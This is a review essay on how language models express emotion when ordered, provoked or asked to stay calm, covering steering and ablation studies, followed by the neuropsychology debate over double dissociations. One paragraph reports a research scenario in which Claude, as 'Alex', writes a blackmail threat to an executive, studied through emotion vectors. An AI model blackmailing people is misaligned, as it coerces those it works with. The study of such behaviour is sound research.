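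## Emotion on order, emotion from the situation, and emotion withheld

The shop's chatbot may receive an order about its tone, an insult, both or neither. Crossing three kinds of order with two kinds of customer gives six cases:

| | Polite question about a refund | Insulting message about a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Order to answer furiously | Ordered anger | Anger with two possible causes |
| No order about tone | No reason for anger | Provoked anger, if the model shows any |
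| Order to stay calm | Calm, with a prompt that mentions tone | Withheld anger |

A researcher could answer most of the question about routes by recording one model's activations in all six cases and then removing parts of the model. Nobody appears to have published that experiment. Several studies each cover one or two of the cases, mostly in different models.

### Angry replies to good news

The fullest study of emotion on order is *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, by Chenxi Wang and colleagues. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 20 neutral scenarios in each of eight everyday areas, such as work and housing. Each scenario had a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, which made 480 event descriptions. The researchers banned explicit emotion words from the set, which they call SEV (Scenario-Event with Valence).

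They then gave each event to LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct under six system prompts, one each for anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. The anger prompt was "Always reply in anger", followed by a limit of two sentences. In one example, the user described a brainstorming session that led to a successful product launch, and the model had to reply angrily. The model followed the instruction about 99% of the time, according to GPT-4o-mini, whose judgements the researchers checked by hand.

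To get a direction for each emotion, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt. For each event, they subtracted the average over the six orders from the activation under that emotion's order, then averaged the differences over all the events. Suppose that, along some direction, the anger order gives 9 for a bad event and 6 for a good one, while the averages over the six orders are 5 and 2. Both differences are 4, because the subtraction removes the extra 3 that the bad event adds under every order.

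This subtraction makes sense if the aim is a direction that works for any event. But it also removes the model's own response to bad news, which was in the data, so the directions capture only what the emotion word in the instruction changed.

### The same emotions without the order

Wang and colleagues next deleted the instruction to express an emotion from the system prompt. Instead, they steered the model by adding an emotion's vector at the last token of the user's message, in layers 11 to 20 of the model's 28. At each layer, the added vector was about a seventh as long as the activation. On a new set of 480 events, 91.22% of the replies expressed the intended emotion.

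They also looked for the neurons and attention heads behind each direction. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by how far its output points along the direction, and tested each head by switching it off and measuring how much of the direction was lost. For each emotion, they assembled a circuit of 560 neurons and heads, taking more from the places where a small push had the largest effect on the final layers. Still without giving the order, they shifted each part of the circuit by the average amount that had distinguished that emotion's order from the others. This "circuit modulation" produced the intended emotion 99.65% of the time.

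| Method, tested on new events | Anger | Surprise | All six emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written order | 100% | 97.5% | 98.96% |
| Steering without an order | 93.3% | 67.7% | 91.22% |
| Circuit modulation without an order | 98.1% | 100% | 99.65% |

These results give an argument for a shared late stage:

1. When the model reads an order to be angry, particular neurons and heads change by measurable amounts.
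2. If researchers delete the order and impose the same changes, the reply is still angry.
3. The later layers therefore don't need the words of the order. Given suitable activations, they can write an angry reply to almost any event.
4. An insult could produce suitable activations too. A model that already has such a stage would have little reason to learn a second one for provoked anger.

The first three steps are well supported for this model, but the fourth is a guess. Wang and colleagues did not test whether bad events activate the anger circuit without an instruction to express anger, although they had the events they needed to do so.

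The imposed changes might also act as an instruction. The vectors came from the end of a prompt that contained the word "anger", so adding them may put the model in the state it would be in if it had just read that word. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was generating the emotion internally, not complying with a cue, because the modulated replies contained spontaneous exclamations such as "Whoa?!" But a model told to sound surprised could easily write the same thing.

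Pairs of the six emotion circuits had an average overlap of about 0.45 for attention heads but only about 0.06 for neurons. The researchers infer that shared attention pathways carry emotional context to neurons specific to each emotion. However, the shared heads might only copy the emotion word from the system prompt, as the three persona heads might.

### What the ablations measured

Circuit modulation tests whether the neurons and heads are sufficient. To test whether they are necessary, Wang and colleagues put the emotion instruction back in the prompt and set the highest-ranked neurons or heads to zero at the prompt's last token. The emotion score fell sharply after they zeroed two to four neurons per layer, then levelled off. Zeroing random neurons barely affected it.

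However, the emotion score is an internal measurement. It sums how far the activation lies along the emotion's direction across all layers. The researchers did not report whether the replies became less angry.

Some of the drop was also guaranteed, because they had ranked the neurons by their contribution to the activation along this direction and then removed the top ones. The residual stream carries each loss forward. If a neuron in layer 10 adds 3 along the direction, that 3 is also present in each of the 17 later layers, so removing the neuron would lower the total across layers by 54, assuming that the direction stays the same and no later layer compensates.

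The ablation also affected only one token. The order remained in the prompt, so attention heads could have read it again while the model wrote each word of the reply. The reply could therefore still have been furious, even with a large drop in the score at the last token of the prompt.

Wang and colleagues also did not test unrelated abilities after the ablation, so we don't know whether the altered model could still write formally when told to or answer an ordinary question. A neurologist who saw a weak smile would check whether the patient could whistle, to find out whether the weakness affected other movements too.

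Directions that track empathy inside a model may not control how empathetic its replies are. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) describes directions that track different kinds of empathy in three models. In Llama and Qwen, removing these directions at every layer lowered the judged empathy of the replies no more than removing random directions did. These tests used 15 examples each, so they could only have detected a large effect. In Gemma, removing one direction slightly lowered one of the empathy scores, but it also shortened the replies from about 100 words to 66.

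### A second model gives a messier picture

When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, orders and steering gave very different results, and circuit modulation needed twice the strength to have much effect on several emotions.

| Emotion | Written order | Steering | Circuit modulation at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 95.8% | 0.6% | 18.3% |
| Fear | 93.5% | 0.0% | 40.6% |
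| Sadness | 87.3% | 4.9% | 56.7% |
| Disgust | 88.3% | 3.7% | 100% |
| Happiness | 90.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Surprise | 94.2% | 92.6% | 94.8% |

Steering worked for happiness and surprise but almost never for the four negative emotions. Wang and colleagues think this is because safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotion. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen sounded angry 96% of the time when told to. If training had disabled the stage that produces angry text, instructions would have failed too.

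An order may both specify an emotion and make it an acceptable way to answer, while a vector only specifies the emotion. In that case, ordered anger would depend on permission, which provoked anger lacks. A more mundane explanation is that the steering settings suited Llama better than Qwen. Disgust rose from 4% to 100% with the other method, which supports this explanation. Anger, at 18%, is harder to explain this way.

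The Qwen ablations also weaken the case for special attention heads. Removing one random head per layer lowered the emotion score by 129, slightly more than removing the top-ranked head for anger (119) and about twice as much as removing the one for sadness (62). The top-ranked heads did have a larger effect than random ones when the researchers removed eight per layer, which lowered the score by 544 for anger and 323 for random heads. The difference from random removal was much clearer for the top-ranked neurons.

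In Qwen, the changes taken from orders worked better when the event suited the emotion. Double-strength modulation towards anger succeeded for 7.5% of good events, 8% of neutral ones and 39% of bad ones. For sadness, the figures were 32%, 43% and 96%. For happiness, they were 100% for good and neutral events and 60% for bad ones. We would expect this pattern if orders and situations both fed a common stage.

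But this is suggestive at best. The paper gives no figures for the same events without modulation, and a sympathetic reply to bad news may sound sad anyway. That objection is weaker for anger, but even then, two separate routes could each raise the scores of angry words and combine only at the output.

### Emotion that nobody ordered

Situations can reach the same stage as orders only if the model first recognises an emotional situation described without emotional language. Keeman (2026) tested this recognition in *Whether, Not Which* with 96 short scenes. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a small urn stands by a man's photo. Each of eight emotions appeared in three kinds of situation, so a probe could not identify grief just by detecting that a text was about death.

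In all six models (base and chat versions of two Llama models and one Gemma model), a probe perfectly separated the emotional scenes from neutral ones. Probes for identifying one of the eight emotions did 1% to 7% worse on these scenes than on texts with emotion words. Keeman then copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on the scenes. This made the models better at naming the emotion in the scene, even when the copied activations came from a text about a different emotion.

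Keeman concludes that the two kinds of text share a representation, and that the copied activations transferred a general signal that something emotional was happening. The word "furiously" and an infuriating scene might therefore both produce this general signal, but it is less clear that they share a representation of anger in particular. The models only had to label the emotion, and a model could recognise emotions in the same way regardless of how it handled them in its own replies.

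Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, compared how models recognize emotion with how they express it. They gave Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B messages with known emotions under three conditions: no system prompt, the system prompt "You are very emotional", and a system prompt telling the model that it always remains calm and composed. A larger Qwen model classified the emotion of each reply.

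Probes identified the user's emotion from the final layer 79% of the time in Qwen and 77% in LLaMA. Yet without a system prompt, Qwen replied angrily to only 18% of angry messages and LLaMA to 16%. Telling the models to be emotional mostly made their replies sad. Qwen's rate of sad replies to sad users rose from 56% to 95%, but only 15% of all its sad replies went to sad users. Its rate of angry replies to angry users fell from 18% to 9%. The calm prompt made little difference overall, though it reduced Qwen's rate of angry replies to angry users to 6%.

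Zhang and Zhong conclude that a model's representation of an emotion differs from its policy for expressing it. The distinction is useful because damage to either could remove provoked anger. A model might fail to register an insult, or it might register the insult and have a policy of answering politely.

But the probes tracked the user's emotion. A shop assistant who notices that a customer is angry and answers kindly isn't necessarily hiding anger. Zhang and Zhong also found traces of the user's emotion hundreds of tokens into the reply, with anger and fear lasting longest. A probe could pick this up because the model keeps attending to the user's message, or because a reply to an angry person contains apologies. Zhang and Zhong also say that system prompts change the model's internal emotional state, but their evidence for this is the tone of the replies.

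*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a similar gap in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model that sounded angry nearly every time it was told to. Words that expressed the user's emotion received almost twice as much attention per token as the user's other words. Even so, in 77% of examples the reply matched the user's emotion less well than the user's own message did, and the difference was largest for "angry" and "furious". The model can evidently detect anger in a message and write angry replies, but by default it doesn't reply angrily to an angry message.

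Comparing orders with situations is also difficult because the "desperate" vector may partly track failure. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that Claude's emotion vectors in general represent kinds of situation, which correlate with emotions because people describe situations in emotional language. Ordering Claude to sound desperate about a pleasant afternoon would help test this, because the order calls for the emotion without the situation. If the text sounded desperate while the vector stayed inactive, the vector would probably be tracking situations, and its inactivity wouldn't prove that instructions take a separate route.

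### Telling a frustrated model to stay calm

Most of these models rarely become angry unless instructed to, so Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, is better for studying provoked anger. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave it unsolvable number puzzles and rejected each answer, usually with a neutral request to try again. Another model scored the frustration in Gemma's replies from 0 to 10.

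The prompts did not ask for any emotion, but Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 over eight turns. More than 70% of these conversations scored at least 5, which indicates strong negative emotion, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Some of Gemma's replies broke down into capital letters and strings of sad faces.

The researchers also tried to calm Gemma with prompts. They told it that it was naturally calm and centred, and that finding a solution and proving there was none were both wins. In three-turn conversations, its average score fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more. This is the closest anyone has come to testing an order against an elicited emotion, and the emotion sometimes persisted despite the order. But the prompts also gave Gemma a way to succeed without finding a solution, so some of the improvement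 may have come from changing the situation.

Training was much more effective. Soligo and colleagues used 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. High-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. Training only layers 30 to 35 of the model's 62 worked almost as well as training them all, while training only the layers from 40 onwards did not work well. An internal measure of emotion in the middle layers also fell, even when the trained model was processing highly frustrated text. Training therefore seems to have stopped the emotion from building up, rather than hiding it at the end.

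The trained Gemma resembles a patient who no longer smiles at jokes. Testing the rest of the comparison would require telling the model to sound frustrated, which Soligo and colleagues did not report doing. They found that its scores on a test of emotional understanding had not dropped, but a model could understand frustration without being able to express it on request.

One of their results suggests that the trained model might obey. When they started its reply with extremely frustrated text and let it continue, 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or more, so the model could still produce frustrated text once something else had started it. This would fit with training having blocked the early stage for provoked frustration but left intact a later stage for writing it. However, continuing a pattern isn't the same as obeying an order, so the direct test is still needed. It would be easy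 to run because Gemma is an open model.

### Anger that the reply does not show

Soligo and colleagues worry that a more capable model could learn to hide an emotion while still acting on it. But an order to hide an emotion may activate that emotion, much as orders not to use a word produced vectors that made the word more likely.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) studied orders to avoid a topic, which they illustrate with a request to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes detected the forbidden concept more strongly than when the prompt had not raised it, even when the model obeyed. At the last token, the effect peaked in the first few layers and then faded. A few middle-layer attention heads attended more to the forbidden words than when the model was free to discuss them. The replies also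 stayed closer in meaning to the forbidden concept.

Traces of anger inside a calm reply to an insult therefore prove little unless they are stronger than the traces the same instruction produces when the customer is polite.

Anthropic's researchers looked for withheld emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 differently, by generating dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and shows another. In one, Cameron has missed a third promotion and is privately desperate about medical bills, but tells a colleague that the successful candidate will do well. The researchers used 15 emotions, which gave 210 combinations of felt and displayed emotion, and generated 100 dialogues for each combination.

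To find a representation of what the speaker felt inside, the researchers averaged the activations over the speaker's lines and computed a vector for each hidden emotion. The resulting vectors instead represented people deflecting an emotion, and the researchers call them emotion deflection vectors. The one for anger was active when people said things like "I am not angry" in situations where they might well be.

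Each deflection vector had a very low cosine similarity with the story-based vector for the same emotion. Part of a deflection vector reflects the emotion on display, so the anger deflection vector was more similar to the story-based vectors for "docile" and "hurt". But when the researchers removed everything the story-based vectors could explain, about 80% of each deflection vector's length remained. The remainder still raised the scores of words related to the hidden emotion.

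Steering gave the clearest evidence that the two kinds of vector do different things. The researchers had Claude continue a conversation in which a friend offers to help David, who is grieving for his grandmother. Without steering, David said that he felt lost without her. When they added the deflection vector for sadness, he denied his sadness, saying that he was fine and needed to be alone. When they subtracted the story-based sadness vector, he seemed closer to happiness, excited and glad to see his friend.

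The other published examples are less consistent. Adding the deflection vector for desperation or fear also made David deny the emotion, but adding the one for anger made him say he was hurt. When the story-based anger vector was subtracted, he claimed to be very happy, but when the story-based fear vector was subtracted, he calmly explained that someone was threatening to kill him.

The researchers also tested Claude with insults like those from the shop's customer, such as calling it useless or stupid. Claude replied calmly, and the anger deflection vector was active while the story-based anger vector was not. When users described an injustice instead, such as a neighbour beating his children, Claude did not hold back its negative response and the deflection vector stayed inactive. Calm and neutral prompts did not activate it either, once the researchers had removed its overlap with displayed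 emotions. However, some very friendly prompts did activate it, and the researchers could not explain why.

So when Claude answers an insult politely, it seems to represent that the situation calls for anger and that the speaker isn't showing it, rather than producing ordinary anger and then blocking it. In the usual account of a person keeping a straight face, by contrast, the emotional pathway is active and the voluntary one inhibits it.

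The blackmail scenario gave the researchers a way to check whether deflection was hidden anger. While Claude, as Alex, wrote its politely worded threat to the executive, the anger deflection vector was active and the story-based anger vector was much less so. But steering with the deflection vectors changed the rate of blackmail only modestly or not at all, whereas steering with several story-based vectors had changed it a great deal. If the anger deflection vector represented rage, adding enough of it should have had a larger effect.

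They tried once more to find a lasting inner emotion. They trained a single probe to choose among 15 emotions, using five kinds of text that all began with a statement of how the speaker felt. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the speaker does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
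| Writes a story with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The researchers distrust the probe's 76% result for hidden emotion as evidence that Claude keeps track of what a speaker privately feels, because the probe failed on ordinary documents. Its values on those documents were very low, and the passages with the highest values contained little discernible emotion. The researchers suspect that the probe learned quirks of the training dialogues.

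The pattern in the table supports their suspicion. The probe did better when the speaker was hiding the emotion or talking about somebody else's than when the speaker showed it, which is the reverse of what we would expect from a probe for emotion. Every text also named the emotion at the start, so the probe may have been detecting that word as attention carried it forward. If Claude has a lasting representation of a character's mood, the researchers think it is either non-linear or stored in the information that attention looks up when needed.

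### Scoring the three hypotheses

None of these models has provided evidence on both ordered and provoked emotion. The evidence on ordered anger comes from Llama and Qwen, that on provoked distress comes from Gemma, and Claude mostly answers insults without anger. Any ranking of the hypotheses therefore assumes that the models work in broadly similar ways.

The explanation that best fits the evidence is that instructions and emotions have separate early stages and share a late one. Llama's late layers can write angry replies without an instruction to be angry, and Gemma can still continue frustrated text after training has removed nearly all the frustration it shows when provoked. Both results suggest that several causes can reach a stage that writes emotional text, but nobody has shown an insult and an instruction reaching the same stage.

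Two separate routes remain possible for the same reason. Wang and colleagues' method would have produced the same results if the parts they found were used only for emotion on order. The model would then need two late mechanisms for writing angry text, which seems wasteful, but models do contain redundant parts.

A single shared route is the least likely of the three because it fits poorly with results from both Qwen and Claude. In Qwen, an order to be angry nearly always worked, but the emotion direction alone almost never did. In Claude, an insult mainly activates representations of apology and deflection, which an order to sound furious has no obvious reason to involve.

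Telling the trained Gemma to sound frustrated could change this ranking. If it could no longer do so, the case for a single shared route would become much stronger. If it complied as readily as it did before the training, a single route would be very hard to defend, but the other two hypotheses would both remain possible.

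## What a double dissociation shows in patients, and what critics dispute

Each hypothesis's predictions about damage rely on a form of reasoning that neuropsychologists have used and disputed for decades. The physician Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud stated in 1825 the principle that two activities are separate if each can fail without the other. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern "double dissociation" in 1955.

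Teuber was discussing damage to both temporal lobes, which makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. In *Double Dissociation*, a philosopher's defence of the method, Davies (2010) explains that showing the same damage spares touch would not have been enough, because sight might be more vulnerable than touch to injury in that region. Teuber wanted a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who had trouble telling things apart by touch but could still do so by sight.

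A well-known pair of patients soon emerged from memory research. In the 1960s, most psychologists believed that new information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this view. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, he could still repeat six digits but could not retain new events. Elizabeth Warrington then described KF, who had suffered a severe head injury. When given two digits, he could repeat only the first, yet he learned new material normally. The two cases persuaded many psychologists that information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken words.

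### The argument and its premises

Applied to smiling, the argument runs as follows:

1. Patient A smiles evenly at a joke but not on request.
2. Patient B, whose damage is elsewhere, smiles evenly on request but not at a joke.
3. Brain damage removes or weakens parts of a system but does not add new ones.
4. The two tests measure the abilities they are meant to measure.
5. The two patients' brains were organised alike before the injuries.
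6. The patients are not just extreme cases of chance variation in the effects of damage.
7. So, probably, each kind of smile depends on something that the other does not need, or needs less.

The conclusion allows the two smiles to share a great deal, including the facial nucleus. It says only that the sharing is incomplete.

The next table uses invented scores to show why the argument depends on both patients. The scores measure how evenly the mouth moves, and a healthy person would score at least 85 out of 100.

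| Invented patient | Smile on request | Smile at a joke |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 90 |
| D | 30 | 10 |

Patient A alone would not show that the two smiles use separate pathways. A single pathway could serve both, and a real laugh might send stronger signals through it than a request does. An even smile might then need 60% of the pathway's fibres on request but only 30% at a joke, so a stroke that left 45% would spoil the smile on request and spare the smile at a joke. Shallice, in the 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, called this a resource artefact. His example was a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

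Patient B's case rules out this explanation, because Patient B smiles evenly on request but not at a joke. If both smiles used one pathway, an even smile on request would require at least 60% of its fibres. That is more than enough for an even smile at a joke, so damage to that pathway could not affect only the smile at a joke.

Shallice also warned that two patients with opposite patterns don't always show that there are separate pathways. Patient C smiles better at a joke and patient D smiles better on request, but C beats D on both tests and may have less damage. A single pathway could produce their scores if smiling on request got steadily worse with damage, while smiling at a joke changed little at first and then got much worse. With A and B, each patient beats the other on one test. Davies argues that this pattern matters more than whether each patient's better score is normal.

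Even a crossed pattern rules out only explanations in which both smiles depend on a single shared resource and having more of it never makes either smile worse. Both smiles could instead use the same two parts of the brain, with one relying heavily on the first part and the other on the second. Partial damage to one part in A and to the other in B could then produce their scores, even though neither part serves only one smile.

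### Objections about the patients

The premise that damage only subtracts looks doubtful because people recover and find other ways of doing things. Davies replies that these workarounds usually put surviving parts to new use rather than adding parts. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) damaged a simulated neural network and found that some of its scores went up. This is still consistent with the premise, which is only that damage adds no new parts, because removing a part that was causing mistakes can improve performance. The exaggerated emotional movement in some people with volitional facial paresis may be a similar case, and nobody supposes that the stroke gave them a new pathway.

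Tests can also fail to measure what they seem to measure. Someone with depression might not laugh at a doctor's joke, and someone with a language disorder might not understand a request to smile. These possibilities poorly explain facial paresis, which affects one side of the face. A patient who missed the joke would not smile on either side, so a smile on the healthy side shows that the patient understood it.

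The assumption that people's brains were alike before injury is harder to check. In research on reading aloud, for example, some people who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings misread irregular words, making "pint" rhyme with "mint", while others with similar losses read them correctly. David Plaut and colleagues suggest that these people relied on meaning to different degrees before they became ill. Max Coltheart, a founder of cognitive neuropsychology, calls this explanation circular, and Davies notes that there may be no independent evidence of how a patient read beforehand. If such differences are common, two patients could form a double dissociation because their brains had divided the same work differently. The usual reply is that people may differ in how efficient each component is but not in which components they have. Psychologists who average the results of healthy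 volunteers make the same assumption, so this weakness is not specific to research on patients.

The most serious of these objections is that a double dissociation can arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett trained a network to form the plurals of nouns and the past tenses of verbs. It had one layer of 200 units between input and output and no separate route for any kind of word. They then made 1,065 damaged copies, each missing a different random 3% of the connections. Most copies were moderately impaired on everything, but some did much better on regular verbs than on irregular nouns, and others did the reverse. Since every copy had the same amount of damage, the differences came from which connections it happened to lose. Juola and Plunkett compare this to a neurologist who sees many unremarkable head injuries and publishes the unusual ones.

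In a larger experiment of the same kind, Plunkett and Bandelow (2006), in *Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology*, made 13,720 damaged copies, this time removing 1% of the connections. Their strictest definition of a dissociation required at least 95% of the undamaged network's score on one kind of verb and at most 50% on the other. By that standard, 126 copies kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and a single copy did the opposite. If we drew two copies at random, the chance of getting one of each would be

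2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

A researcher who searched all the copies would be certain to find a pair, even though such cases are rare. Whether chance can explain a published double dissociation therefore depends on how many ordinary patients went unreported, and journals seldom include that number. *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy* (Goldberg, 1995) argues for similar reasons that neuropsychologists rely too much on strong dissociations, which are rare, and should consider all the effects of brain lesions.

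Better statistics help only a little. *Wanted* (Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, 2003) proposed criteria for a dissociation that rarely misclassify a healthy person as having one. These criteria guard against mistaking ordinary differences between people for the effects of an injury, but they don't account for chance in which connections an injury destroys.

The relative frequency of the two disorders is more informative. Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a single system should make one dissociation much more common than the other, as it did in their network, whereas separate systems could produce an even or an uneven split. Pure emotional facial paresis is rare, which gives the chance explanation some support, but the true ratio is unknown because some cases go undiagnosed.

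### A crossed pattern without separate modules

*Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examines a network that Plaut and Shallice built to read words aloud. The network produced crossed deficits on average over many lesions, so Plaut's objection does not depend on chance. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes the network and its scores in detail.

They taught the network 20 concrete and 20 abstract words in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". The network turned a word's letters into a meaning, then the meaning into sounds. It represented meanings with 98 features, such as "made of metal" or "has duration". Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words had 4.7, because people generally find it easier to say things about a rope than about a role.

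The network used two sets of connections to find a word's meaning. A direct pathway ran from the letters through a layer of intermediate units to the meaning units and produced a rough first version of the meaning. A loop between the meaning units and ten "clean-up" units then corrected it. Both sets processed every word.

Plaut and Shallice removed random connections from one place at a time, repeating each lesion 50 times. The table gives the average percentage of words read correctly after two of the lesions. Before any damage, the network read all 40 words.

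| Connections removed | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from the letters to the intermediate units | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| 70% of those from the meaning units to the clean-up units | 28.4 | 42.7 |

These scores cross in the way Shallice required. The first lesion did less harm to concrete words than to abstract words, and less harm to concrete words than the second lesion did. The pattern was reversed for the second lesion, which did less harm to abstract words on both comparisons.

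This happens because concrete words have more features than abstract words. A concrete word activates many meaning units, which drive the clean-up loop strongly, so the loop can correct errors from a damaged direct pathway. An abstract word activates too few units for the loop to correct much, so it depends more on the direct pathway. When most of the loop is gone, concrete words lose that correction, but the direct pathway can still handle many abstract words by itself.

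Real patients show the same two patterns. KF, the patient with the poor digit span, read 73% of concrete words and 14% of abstract ones, while another patient, CAV, read 36% and 55%. The traditional inference would be that the brain has one module for concrete words and another for abstract words, but the network showed both patterns without having either module.

How much this damages the traditional inference depends on what counts as a module. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, thinks the disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology. The direct pathway and the clean-up loop do different jobs, so a researcher who saw the crossed scores would have been right to infer two specialised parts, but wrong to name them after the two kinds of word. Bullinaria also reports, from earlier work with the cognitive scientist Nick Chater, that networks without specialised parts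 yield only single dissociations, provided they are large enough that no individual unit acts as a module. He allows an exception when one kind of word is irregular but very common and the other is regular but rare. Plaut's result therefore refutes the strong conclusion that each ability has its own module, but not the weaker conclusion in the list above, that each ability depends on something the other needs less.

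Plaut's second finding is a bigger problem for studies of single patients. The scores in the table are averages, and lesions of the same size in the same place had different effects. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) explains that damage to either set of connections could occasionally produce either deficit. A neurologist who has one patient with each deficit might therefore be wrong about which part of the brain does what.

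Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network, which linked letters directly to meanings and meanings to one another. They trained ten versions, copied each ten times and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections. Damage to the links from letters to meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the links among meanings hurt concrete words almost exclusively. The researchers call the first result a double dissociation, but their criterion is generous, because a copy counted if it did worse on one kind of word by any margin. Shallice would also have asked whether the scores crossed.

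Double dissociations can also mislead when a system does have modules. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* discusses an experiment on a simple modular electrical system. Damaging it systematically produced double dissociations that did not reliably correspond to its modules.

### Proof, circularity and the best explanation

In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner looked for a pattern of scores that a single process could not produce. A double dissociation is not enough if strengthening one process can help one task and harm another. Christopher Kello and colleagues built a network in which raising one setting had this effect. At low values, the network did better on new words than on exceptions to the spelling rules, and at high values it did the reverse.

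In Kadlec and van Rooij's summary, a stronger pattern called a reversed association is enough to infer at least two processes. In a reversed association, the scores on two tests rise together between some patients but move in opposite directions between others. In the invented table, both scores rise from patient D to patient A, but from A to B the score on request rises and the score for the joke falls. Suppose a single process lay behind both smiles, and strengthening it always moved a given score in the same direction. The scores on request (30, 40 and 90) would then put the patients in the order D, A, B. But their scores for the joke in that order are 10, 90 and 40, which rise and then fall, so no such process could produce both sets of scores.

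The proof is valid, but it assumes that each score moves in only one direction. A process that worked best at a middle setting could violate that assumption. "At least two processes" is also a modest conclusion, and Plaut's network satisfies it.

Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone objected in 2001 that the method is circular. Hardly any patient has lost exactly one ability, so researchers have to decide which other impairments to disregard before they call a case pure. They make that decision with a theory of the modules already in mind. When a case turns out to be less pure than it seemed, supporters of rival theories look for purer ones, and researchers never settle on rules for excluding patients.

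This fairly describes some disputes about reading, where theories define the abilities themselves. It applies less well to the face, because anybody can tell a request from a joke without a theory of facial pathways. Assuming that modules exist also doesn't guarantee that researchers will find the patients they look for. Davies mentions one combination that nobody has found, poor processing of speech sounds with normal reading of invented words.

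In the main defence, which builds on Coltheart's work, Davies concedes that a double dissociation proves nothing by itself. Teuber had called it "what is needed for conclusive proof", but by 1968 critics were pointing out that the conclusion does not follow logically. No evidence in science proves an explanatory theory, so scientists choose the best explanation available. Simulations like Plaut's are valuable because they add serious alternative explanations. Before they existed, researchers often compared a two-box diagram with a one-box diagram that didn't explain how damage to a single system could produce both patterns of impairment, so the two-box diagram was easily the better explanation.

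Davies puts the point in terms of probability. Let *R* be the probability of finding the double dissociation if there are two routes, divided by its probability if there is one. Then

odds on two routes afterwards = *R* × odds on two routes before

Davies gives an example with made-up probabilities, in which a brain has only two places, left and right. If there is a single route, it spreads through the whole brain, and two patients have a 0.001 chance of forming a double dissociation wherever their lesions are. If there are two routes and both spread through the whole brain, the chance is also 0.001. If the two routes sit in different places, the chance is 0.1 when the patients' lesions are in different places and 0 when they are in the same place. Davies treats the two layouts of the routes as equally likely, and does the same for the two arrangements of the lesions. The chance given two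 routes is then the average of 0.001, 0.001, 0.1 and 0, which is 0.0255, so *R* is 25.5. Someone who began by thinking a single route 100 times as likely as two would still favour it, but only by about 4 to 1.

If scans show that the two lesions are in different places, only 0.001 and 0.1 remain to be averaged, which gives 0.0505 and raises *R* to 50.5. Knowing where the damage is therefore strengthens the inference, as long as the routes lie in the same places in both patients. If the routes' locations are just as likely to be swapped between the patients as to be the same, *R* falls back to 25.5.

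Coltheart would not accept this use of location, because he holds that facts about brain activity cannot confirm or refute a theory of how the mind processes information. A theory with two modules doesn't specify where they are in the brain. Davies answers that such a theory doesn't predict double dissociations either, since both modules could occupy the same tissue and always fail together. Anyone who counts double dissociations as evidence already assumes something about the brain, so there is no good reason to exclude the location of the damage from the evidence.

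This defence makes the inference reasonable but weaker. The ratio of 25.5 depends on the probability of a double dissociation without separate routes, and the simulations show that this probability can vary enormously. Random damage to Plunkett and Bandelow's network almost never produced a matching pair, whereas targeting damage at different connections in Plaut's network produced crossed scores on average.

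### Why the case of the face is stronger

In the brainstem, one facial disorder comes from lesions at the front and the other from lesions at the back, and this pattern is consistent across patients. Davies's example gives location extra weight in such a case, and the consistency also makes chance a poor explanation. However, there are few cases, and the two patients with strokes in the insula had opposite symptoms from damage to the same structure, which location can't explain without more detail.

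Morecraft and colleagues traced separate sets of fibres from the cortex to the facial nucleus in monkeys. This evidence does not depend on patients, so neither selective reporting nor odd effects of brain damage can account for it. Tracing cannot show which kind of smile each set of fibres serves, but the strength of the limbic input to each cortical area gives a clue, which can be tested in patients.

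Stimulation gives more mixed support. Applying current to an area can reveal its connections in an undamaged brain, where no injury has changed the system. But the responses that Vázquez and colleagues recorded in macaques fit a connected network in the cortex better than two isolated routes, and they provide little evidence about whether the fibres stay separate further down.

An explanation like Plaut's is therefore still plausible for the cortex, where the same areas may contribute to both kinds of smile in different proportions. It is less plausible for the brainstem, because each lesion in Plaut's network impaired both kinds of word, whereas the man with the stroke in the front of the pons still laughed evenly. His laugh seems to have depended very little on the fibres he had lost.

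## Whether a dissociation in a model would mean the same

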